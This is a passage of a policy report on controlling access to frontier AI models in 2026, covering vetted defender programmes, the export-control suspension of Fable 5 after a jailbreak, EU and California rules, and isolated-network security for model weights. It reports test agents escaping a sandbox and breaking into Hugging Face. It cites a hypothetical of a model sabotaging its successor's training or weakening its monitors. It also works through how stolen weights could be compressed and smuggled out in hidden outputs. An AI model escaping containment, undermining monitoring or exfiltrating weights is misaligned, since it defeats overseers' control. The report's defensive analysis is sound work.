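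On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was available to everyone. The thirteen-day delay was long enough to find many flaws and repair a few urgent ones, but hospitals and power companies often take much longer to install a patch. The delay probably helped Google finish its safeguards more than it helped defenders finish their repairs. OpenAI had released a limited version of Astra to the public four weeks earlier, so a longer delay would have restricted access only to Google's own model.

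### How vetted access can leak

The simplest way to get vetted access without passing the checks is to steal it from somebody who has. The attacker who used a legitimate customer's API key for three weeks did this with ordinary access. Anthropic's rule about replacing keys would have limited the attacker to a week at most, unless they could also steal the new key. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses would have stopped the attacker from using the key on another network. A physical security key stops most attempts to trick someone into giving away a password, but it helps much less if the attacker already controls the user's computer.

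None of these measures works against a dishonest insider, whose identity, job and security key are all real. The developer has to detect misuse from the records, which is harder for vetted users than for the public because their permitted work looks like an attack. Anthropic asks some red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance, but a corrupt tester can lie about this, and the model usually cannot detect the lie.

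A state could go further and set up its own security company. An intelligence service could easily afford to employ two certified testers and do a year of genuine business. The operators behind the 2025 espionage campaign had told Claude that they worked for security firms. Anthropic says it considers the risk that an applicant will pass a capability on or that a government will compel access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Its eligibility guidance lists these among its reasons for refusing applicants. This should catch obvious cases, but a patient state would choose a company without these signs.

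The developer's own contractors are another weak point. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day of the Glasswing announcement, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

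Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It said there was no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that outsiders used the model, but weaker evidence that they did no harm, because the claim that they never used it for hacking comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

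If the report is right, the group had the model for two weeks, slightly longer than the head start Google later gave defenders with Argon. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group got Mythos before CISA, the American government's cyber defence agency, and questioned whether a limited release was effective. The case raises a fair question about how Anthropic managed its vendors, but it provides little evidence of how well Anthropic vetted the organisations it chose as defenders, because none of them was the weak point.

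Adding partners adds risk even if each one is careful. If each of *n* organisations has an independent chance *q* of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance, *q*, of being breached (an invented figure). The chance of at least one breach is then about 40% with 50 organisations and about 87% with 200. If better security cuts *q* to 0.1%, the chance for 200 organisations falls to about 18%, less than half the risk of the original 50. A developer can therefore admit many more defenders without adding risk, but only if its requirements actually make them more secure. It therefore matters that so many of the requirements rely on the applicant's word.

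The developer can close a partner's account when it discovers a breach, but it cannot take back the partner's list of unrepaired flaws found with Mythos. An intruder who copies that list gets Mythos's results without using the model. Partners need to guard these lists as carefully as their access to Mythos.

### The case for defenders first

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed a general version of this policy in 2025, which it called "differential access". Developers would restrict access more tightly as a capability becomes more dangerous, but give defenders priority at every level.

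The argument depends on how long a restriction can last. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If attackers are going to get the capability anyway, the developer can still influence who gets it first. A flaw that a defender repairs in the meantime is useless to an attacker who finds it later. Flynn calls this period an "adaptation window".

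Willison, who did not have access, found the argument convincing. He thought the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, though he noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it.

The value of defenders' head start depends on how they use it. Suppose they find 60% of the flaws that attackers would later find, and repair half of those before attackers get a similar model. Attackers can still use 70% of the flaws. If defenders instead repair 90% of what they find, attackers can use 46%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it makes sense for Anthropic to shift its attention from finding flaws to repairing them, and why the number of flaws found is a poor measure of success.

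Patches also create a risk for anyone slow to install them, because attackers can learn from a published patch that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. Since Opus 4.8 reproduced most of the known flaws in Anthropic's tests, an attacker may not need a model like Mythos to use that information. The head start mostly protects organisations that update quickly.

The argument is weaker for biology. Vetted scientists can use a model to develop vaccines or detection methods, but they can't protect the population in the weeks between a limited release and a public one. Giving them access is still worthwhile for their research, but it doesn't make a later public release much safer. Restrictions on the most dangerous biological abilities may therefore have to last far longer than those on hacking.

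### Who gets left out

Matin's remark about winners and losers reflects the most common complaint about choosing which organizations get access. The first Glasswing partners included some of the richest companies in the world, which already had excellent security teams. Because Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, the partners may also have learned to use a powerful new tool before their competitors could.

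Anthropic replies that these companies' software runs nearly everywhere, so a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects people who have never heard of Glasswing. That is a good reason to put these companies first, but it doesn't explain how organisations with small budgets will repair their own code. Anthropic has helped them somewhat with donations, and in August it announced a further $35 million in credits to help secure open-source projects. The credits pay for running the model, but much of the shortage is of people to check the results.

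Independent researchers had little chance of getting Mythos Preview in April. They find many serious flaws, often in software whose makers are not looking for them, and some earn their living from the rewards companies pay for reports. Since October they have been able to apply to Anthropic for defensive access, with a decision expected in about two days. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for the tier that allows exploit writing, and a company may not take a reported flaw seriously until someone shows it can be exploited.

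Companies have reason to favour organisations over individuals when granting access, because an organisation can run background checks, control its employees' computers and has a reputation to lose if one of them misbehaves. A person working alone offers fewer such assurances. An established organisation, such as one that runs a rewards programme, could narrow this gap by vouching for researchers and giving them supervised access. It would then share the responsibility for misuse.

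The exclusion of other countries is a harder objection to answer. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries in the June expansion, all friendly to the United States and none in Africa or Latin America. Hospitals in Kenya or Brazil benefit when Microsoft repairs Windows, but perhaps nobody in the programme is checking the software that local firms wrote for those hospitals. Attackers who later get a similar model will have good reason to target that software first.

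Anthropic is concerned that a foreign government might force a local company to hand over its access. This concern is legitimate for some countries, but it justifies refusing direct access more clearly than refusing a scan that returns only a list of repairs. Anthropic says it wants to widen the programme's reach much further, but it reviews every application for the highest tier, including those from organisations abroad, together with the US government.

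## How law and government control access to a model

A government can also decide who may use a model. The main legal tool for this in the United States is export control, which Congress designed for goods, software and technical information that leave the country. In June 2026 the US government applied it to two of Anthropic's models, and every customer worldwide lost access to them.

### What counts as an export

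The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these export controls. A company needs a licence to send certain items abroad, and sometimes to share them with a foreigner in the United States. If a firm in California releases controlled technology to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a "deemed export".

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things BIS might try to control: a model's weights, its dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit the law best because they are a file that someone can send or copy. Some answers may fit too, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Just Security, a legal website, gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for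 a missile guidance system.

Export controls are much harder to apply to ordinary use of a model. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Companies have widely relied on these opinions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote use, presumably because the House thought BIS did not already have it.

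BIS had tried to control weights a year earlier. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last week of the Biden administration, required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations. BIS planned to refuse most applications for destinations outside a list of friendly countries, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. BIS did not think any existing model met the threshold.

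The rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the most powerful open-weight model, since guarding a model's weights does little good when anyone can download a better model. But training compute is a crude measure of danger, and a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one.

To justify the rule, the Federal Register's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. A customer could get some of that help through an API account, but the rule did not restrict API access because API customers receive no weights. It warned cloud companies that they could be liable if foreign customers rented their computers to train a controlled model and then exported the weights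 without a licence. Much like the developers, the government strictly controlled access to the weights but placed almost no controls on access to the model's answers.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The abandoned rule included the control-list category that would have covered model weights.

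### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The order states that the scheme does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

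Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week into that period, on 9 June.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such a letter lets BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without publishing a rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

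Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned that the restriction could also apply to indirect use, such as when a company's internal software sent a foreign employee's request to Fable. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Anthropic's other models kept working.

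The government acted after learning of the Amazon researchers' report on a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it was not an obvious source of hostile claims.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model. Fable stayed offline for several more days, even though it was the version with more safeguards. This difference makes some sense, because Anthropic controlled Mythos mainly by vetting its users, and a way around Fable's classifiers didn't affect that vetting.

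The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to customers worldwide the next day.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's side. In his account, as Rozenshtein reports it, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government imposed the export control reluctantly, as a last resort.

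In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for acting quickly. If officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterwards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the letter, disputed both the facts and the procedure. The company objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. It argued that withdrawing models on this standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted this done under a law with clear procedures and a basis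 in technical facts.

By the end of June, Anthropic had test results that supported its case. Weaker models had found the same flaws, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers had obtained.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in the report in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier wrongly blocks ordinary coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

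The comparison with weaker models is good evidence about the answers Amazon obtained, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the hacking abilities that set Mythos apart, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, offered some outside support. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks's phrase "cyber weapon" is hard to reconcile with an exploit that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce.

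The government was also in a political dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Pete Hegseth, who ran the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the export control. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. This selectivity is a reason to doubt the official explanation, although the government also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model only two weeks later.

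### Does one narrow jailbreak justify withdrawing a model?

A general rule of this kind would amount to a ban on public frontier models. Nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. Before Fable's release, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found a narrow jailbreak for it within hours. A government could reasonably decide that models this capable should not be public, but it should then say so and apply the policy to every developer.

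The case for a temporary withdrawal is better, because at first nobody knows how serious a new jailbreak is. Suppose *p* is the probability that it opens up seriously dangerous abilities, *H* is the expected harm per day if it does, and *C* is the daily cost of taking the model away from everyone. Withdrawal is worthwhile only while

*pH* > *C*.

If *p* is 10%, the possible harm has to be more than ten times the loss from making the model unavailable. If testing brings *p* down to 1%, it has to be more than a hundred times that loss. (These percentages are invented.) The loss includes the work that defenders can't do without the model and the disruption to ordinary customers.

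Much of the necessary testing is quick. Testers can give the same task to weaker public models, and then specialists can spend a few days trying to extend the jailbreak to worse tasks. A short suspension for this might have been reasonable, but the controls on Fable lasted 18 days, even though Anthropic reported on the first evening that other public models could find the flaws. The government could also have asked for broader blocks on the affected type of request, which would have disrupted honest customers much less than losing the model.

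Nationality was a poor way to decide who to exclude. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and a foreign intelligence service that bought access through a reseller wouldn't reveal its origin. The directive stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't apply it as written. If Anthropic had done so, some of its own researchers would have lost access to the model when the company needed them to repair the model's safeguards.

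### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

Commerce gave two legal grounds in its letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep American items from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports some concern about those services, but knows of no precedent for using this regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

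Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States. Letting them use Fable is a deemed export only if Anthropic "releases" technology to them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in 2016 that a merely theoretical chance of access to technology is not a release. Fable customers never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

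The government could reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a rival who collects enough of a model's answers can use them to copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review compares distillation with reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the form that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes do this with great effort, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison weakens the government's legal argument, although distillation can transfer an ability without anyone reconstructing the original model.

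Commerce might have had a better case arguing that particular answers were controlled technology, since Anthropic does release answers to its customers. But the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models themselves and identified no controlled items that the answers would help someone make.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the lawsuit much less urgent. Any company that sells AI services to foreigners still faces legal uncertainty, because BIS could send another letter at any time. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical thresholds, so that developers would know in advance which models it covers.

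### GPT-5.6 Sol and the unpublished framework

On the day the government partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI began a restricted release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had shown the model to the government beforehand and planned to open it to the public. At the government's request, it instead started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. AsiaOne reported that there were roughly 20 partners. The government approved them one by one, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

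OpenAI did not consider Sol Critical for hacking under its own policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours on high-end chips looking for universal jailbreaks.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government control the long-term default. It said the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It went along with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Axios reported on 8 July that the government had cleared the model for a broad launch.

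OpenAI did not name the approved customers, so outsiders could not judge whether the government had chosen the organisations most in need of a head start. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that appointees were deciding who got access without any law, process or oversight.

The government finished its voluntary framework on 3 August but disclosed neither the document nor the tests, and gave no date for companies to begin using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner asks, among other things, which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The second question matters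 for safety because British government testers have found some of the most important jailbreaks.

Release vetting therefore remains formally voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says it is licensing in practice, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Some evidence supports this view. Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Google took part in the scheme before releasing Gemini 4 Argon.

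But a strict licensing system would probably have kept more models from the public. Since the summer, OpenAI has released a limited version of Astra, a model that OpenAI gave its highest rating for hacking, and Google opened Argon to everyone after 13 days. The government seems to have obtained an early look at each model and some influence over who uses it first, backed by the threat of another letter if a company refuses. While the framework is secret, it is impossible to judge how much the government uses this influence.

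The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly. It wants Congress to make that power temporary, require the government to disclose its use, and let courts review it. Anthropic has also called for rules set in law that apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Can answers be trade secrets?

Developers can also sue people who misuse access. Trade secret law fairly clearly protects weights, because the developer keeps them secret and they are valuable partly for that reason. A model's ordinary answers are much harder to protect, since anyone with an account can get them.

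*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) considers the developers' best argument, which is that companies distilling on a large scale use networks of false accounts, and sometimes jailbreaks, to learn more than an ordinary customer could. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a firm that had collected huge numbers of life insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get an individual quote, but together the quotes reproduced enough of a private database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the case helps AI companies, because distillation does not copy a database and *Compulife* also involved allegations of copied software code.

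He thinks the answer might be different if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic has since reported that distillers found ways to access Claude's hidden reasoning, and has built defences against them. A claim limited to that reasoning now looks more plausible than one covering ordinary answers, because the developer can show that it tried to keep the reasoning secret.

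Sokhansanj sees more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms of service has generally not been enough to violate the act. Someone who returns under a false identity after the developer bans them may face more legal risk. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials to extract records from a public state website.

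The law helps a developer more with enforcing bans than with controlling what customers do with the model's answers. A developer that checks identities and closes suspicious accounts strengthens its legal position as well as its security. But a stronger legal position helps little against a company in China that distills the model, because an American judgment is hard to enforce there.

### The November rule on remote use of chips

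A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses remote access to chips. Chinese AI companies had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China without importing them. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

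Controlling chips is a more traditional use of BIS's authority. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as an inventory of goods with serial numbers. Chips provide such a chokepoint. By attaching the licence to the chips, BIS can restrict how people use them remotely without having to argue that a prompt and its answer are an export.

The rule could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train a model on distilled answers, or to run one whose weights it had stolen. It targets companies that need large amounts of computing power for their own models, and does little to stop a spy who opens an ordinary account and asks Claude for help with an attack.

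### What the EU and California require

The European Union and California regulate developers through standing laws that don't require permission before each release. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, explains how developers can meet them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them.

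| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Weights | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment it runs on | A published plan that includes protection of unreleased weights against theft and tampering |
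| Public access | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, and reports of serious incidents | A public report on each new model, including a summary of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks |
| Internal use | Mostly exempt if the model serves purely internal processes and never goes on the market | A plan for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, with regular summaries to the state's emergency office |

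Neither law sets a RAND-style security level for weights. The EU code requires developers to consider insiders, outside attackers who don't work for a state, and any other attackers they expect. It exempts a model from these security measures if anyone can download a more capable one. The abandoned American rule had a similar exemption, but it compared models by the computing power used to train them rather than by their capabilities.

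On public access, the EU goes further than California because it requires developers to reduce the risks they find as well as describe them. The code mentions limiting an API to vetted users as one way to do this, but does not require vetting for any particular capability. A company can use classifiers instead if it can show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

California is stricter than the EU about models that stay inside the company. A developer that never sells its strongest model can avoid most of the EU's duties, but SB 53 still requires it to assess whether internal use could cause a catastrophe, including by the model evading human control. The developer largely sets its own standard for this assessment, and California checks whether it does what it promised. Each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million, which is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

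The AI Act also gives the European Commission a power similar to the one the US government used in June. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and may first open a formal dialogue about the risk. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

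## Internal-only deployment behind an isolated network

A developer that keeps its strongest model for its own staff and systems doesn't need a programme to vet customers or a classifier to judge their requests. In the strictest version of this policy, the computers that run the model have no connection to the outside world.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build such a system. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published this preliminary draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The group worked with senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work.

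In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says that current best practice at AI companies falls short of Security Level 5 (SL5), and it thinks companies will probably automate AI research before they reach that level. The group aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a developer to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to.

### How the isolated network works

The design has an outer and an inner part. The outer part, called the SL5 Network, has no connections to the internet or any other outside network. It can cover several sites joined by encrypted lines, each with two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

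The network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the only machines that can read the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Nobody can write and run code interactively there. Experiments designed by AI models run in a confined environment outside the enclave.

A hardware device limits how much data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls the software undetected. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure for the limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attacker the developer has in mind.

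The draft lists four kinds of asset to protect: the models, the research and software that would help an adversary build similar ones, the models' inputs, and their outputs. An adversary could use inputs to corrupt a model and outputs to distil or reverse-engineer it. The draft builds on the five levels in RAND's 2024 study, but those levels exclude misuse of APIs, so the draft's scope is broader in this respect.

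These rules make an ordinary public service impossible, since customers cannot send requests to a computer with no outside connection. Under the draft, the network contains no publicly accessible components. Thiergart and colleagues accept this restriction because their main intended user is a company close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company to get more value from using its model for research than from selling access to it.

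The standard applies only to models that the company itself designates as needing this protection. The company could still sell a less dangerous model from an ordinary data centre.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

A limit on outgoing data works because a large model is an enormous file. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the hardware lets 1 gigabyte a day out of the enclave, copying the whole file takes 1,000 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance.

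A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. In general, if *M* is the size of the model, *c* the factor by which the thief shrinks it and *R* the amount of data the thief can send per day, the number of days is

*T* = *M* / (*cR*).

Tenfold compression would cut the time needed to steal the weights to 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model. Developers need their compressed models to run quickly, but a thief only needs to get the file out and can repair the damage later with further training.

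Brown and colleagues compressed a small model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After they retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developer had used, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was 1.6% lower than the original's. They call this 16-fold compression, but they count from roughly two bytes per weight. This example starts from one byte per weight, so the equivalent figure is about sevenfold. Tenfold compression is therefore a little more than they demonstrated on a working model.

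They also suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink to 0.1 bits per weight. This is less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals rather than on a test of the recovered model.

A longer theft gives the defender more chances to notice it. If the defender has a probability *p* of detecting the thief each day, a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The last column of the table assumes that *p* is 1%, an invented figure.

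| Bits per weight | Size of the file | Days at 1 gigabyte a day | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (no compression) | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1.15 (achieved on a small model) | 144 GB | 144 | 24% |
| 0.8 (tenfold compression) | 100 GB | 100 | 37% |
| 0.1 (suggested for a large model) | 12.5 GB | 12.5 | 88% |

If the figure in the last row is right, a limit of 1 gigabyte a day is too high for this model. A limit of 100 megabytes a day would bring the time needed to move the file back up to 125 days. Even then, the thief would only have moved it from the enclave to the wider SL5 Network, and would still have to get it out of the building.

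A tight limit on data leaving the enclave reduces how much useful output the developer gets. At 4 bytes per token, 1 gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, so 250 AI research agents each sending out a million tokens a day would use up a daily limit of 1 gigabyte. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's step-by-step reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models carry it out.

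A popular public service can't use this defence. If it sends its customers a trillion tokens a day, at 4 bytes each, that comes to 4 terabytes, four times the size of the uncompressed model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

A thief who has broken into the servers of such a service could hide pieces of the weights in its answers to accounts the thief controls. If these accounts receive 1% of the traffic and a tenth of the data they receive can carry hidden material, the thief gets 4 gigabytes a day. With the weights compressed to 1.15 bits each, the thief would have the whole model in 36 days.

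The limit protects outputs much less well than it protects weights. If a typical answer is 1,000 tokens long, 250,000 answers fit into 1 gigabyte. The 150,000 exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 would fit into a single day's allowance. The developer has to rely on the network's isolation and on the people who work inside it to protect the outputs.

### Letting recognised traffic through

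Brundage's deep vault, proposed a year before the SL5 draft, would serve customers by letting a set volume of "white-listed" queries and responses through each day. Anything that didn't fit the expected pattern would trigger a careful review, and several people would have to approve any transfer of the weights.

The volume limit is the same idea as the cap on an enclave, and is just as difficult to apply to a mass-market product. Checking the format of an answer doesn't help much either, because data can be hidden in text that looks normal. Software that verifies whether the model produced a given answer makes this harder.

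Brundage's design could work better for a small service. An allowance of 250 million tokens a day would give 25,000 vetted users 10,000 tokens each, or about 7,500 words. Most of the 2026 vetting programmes set out to serve fewer people than that with their strongest models, though a programmer running agents all day would find the allowance very restrictive. The outside connection would break the SL5 rules, and customers could still distil the model, but anyone stealing the weights would face a physical limit.

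### Staff, suppliers and the models themselves

An isolated network keeps out outsiders, so a spy has more reason to recruit someone who already works there. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five levels by what they can access. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas unescorted, and they must do so in pairs. Two people must also authorise sensitive operations on the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can come to government security clearances, but are unsure whether it is close enough. A company may need the government's help to vet people well enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service. Requiring actual clearances would create another problem because, as Brundage points out, American AI companies depend on many people who are not citizens.

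An employee can also misuse the model without stealing its weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Some employees can change the instructions a model works under or connect it to other systems. Internal-only use greatly reduces the number of users, but each remaining user may have far more power than a customer.

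Attackers can also get in through suppliers. The draft calls for chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the server. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet this requirement, because some of their protections depend on a separate processor and commercial chips aren't designed to resist physical attack. Adding such features takes years, so developers have to negotiate with chip makers well in advance.

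Data and software must also be brought into the network, and an attacker can hide harmful material in them, such as text that corrupts a model during training. The draft requires a separate staging area where automated systems screen everything and people review what the systems flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no existing method reliably detects such material when prepared by a sophisticated adversary.

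The model itself may also misbehave by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the network. The draft describes such a model as a kind of insider threat, but leaves specific measures against it to later versions.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents, which ran mainly on a research model OpenAI never meant to release, escaped and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the test lacked safeguards that protect the company's public products. In later tests, the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week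 after it happened.

The agents had reached the internet through a support service that was allowed to download software. A fully isolated network would have removed that route. Isolation would do less to stop a model from causing trouble inside the company, where it may be writing its successor's code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes how such a model could alter the successor's training or weaken the systems that monitor it. The scenario is hypothetical, but a model could carry it out more easily as staff hand more of the research over to AI.

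### Dangerous findings from unreleased models

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so every correct implementation shares them. The newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers are not affected, and the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

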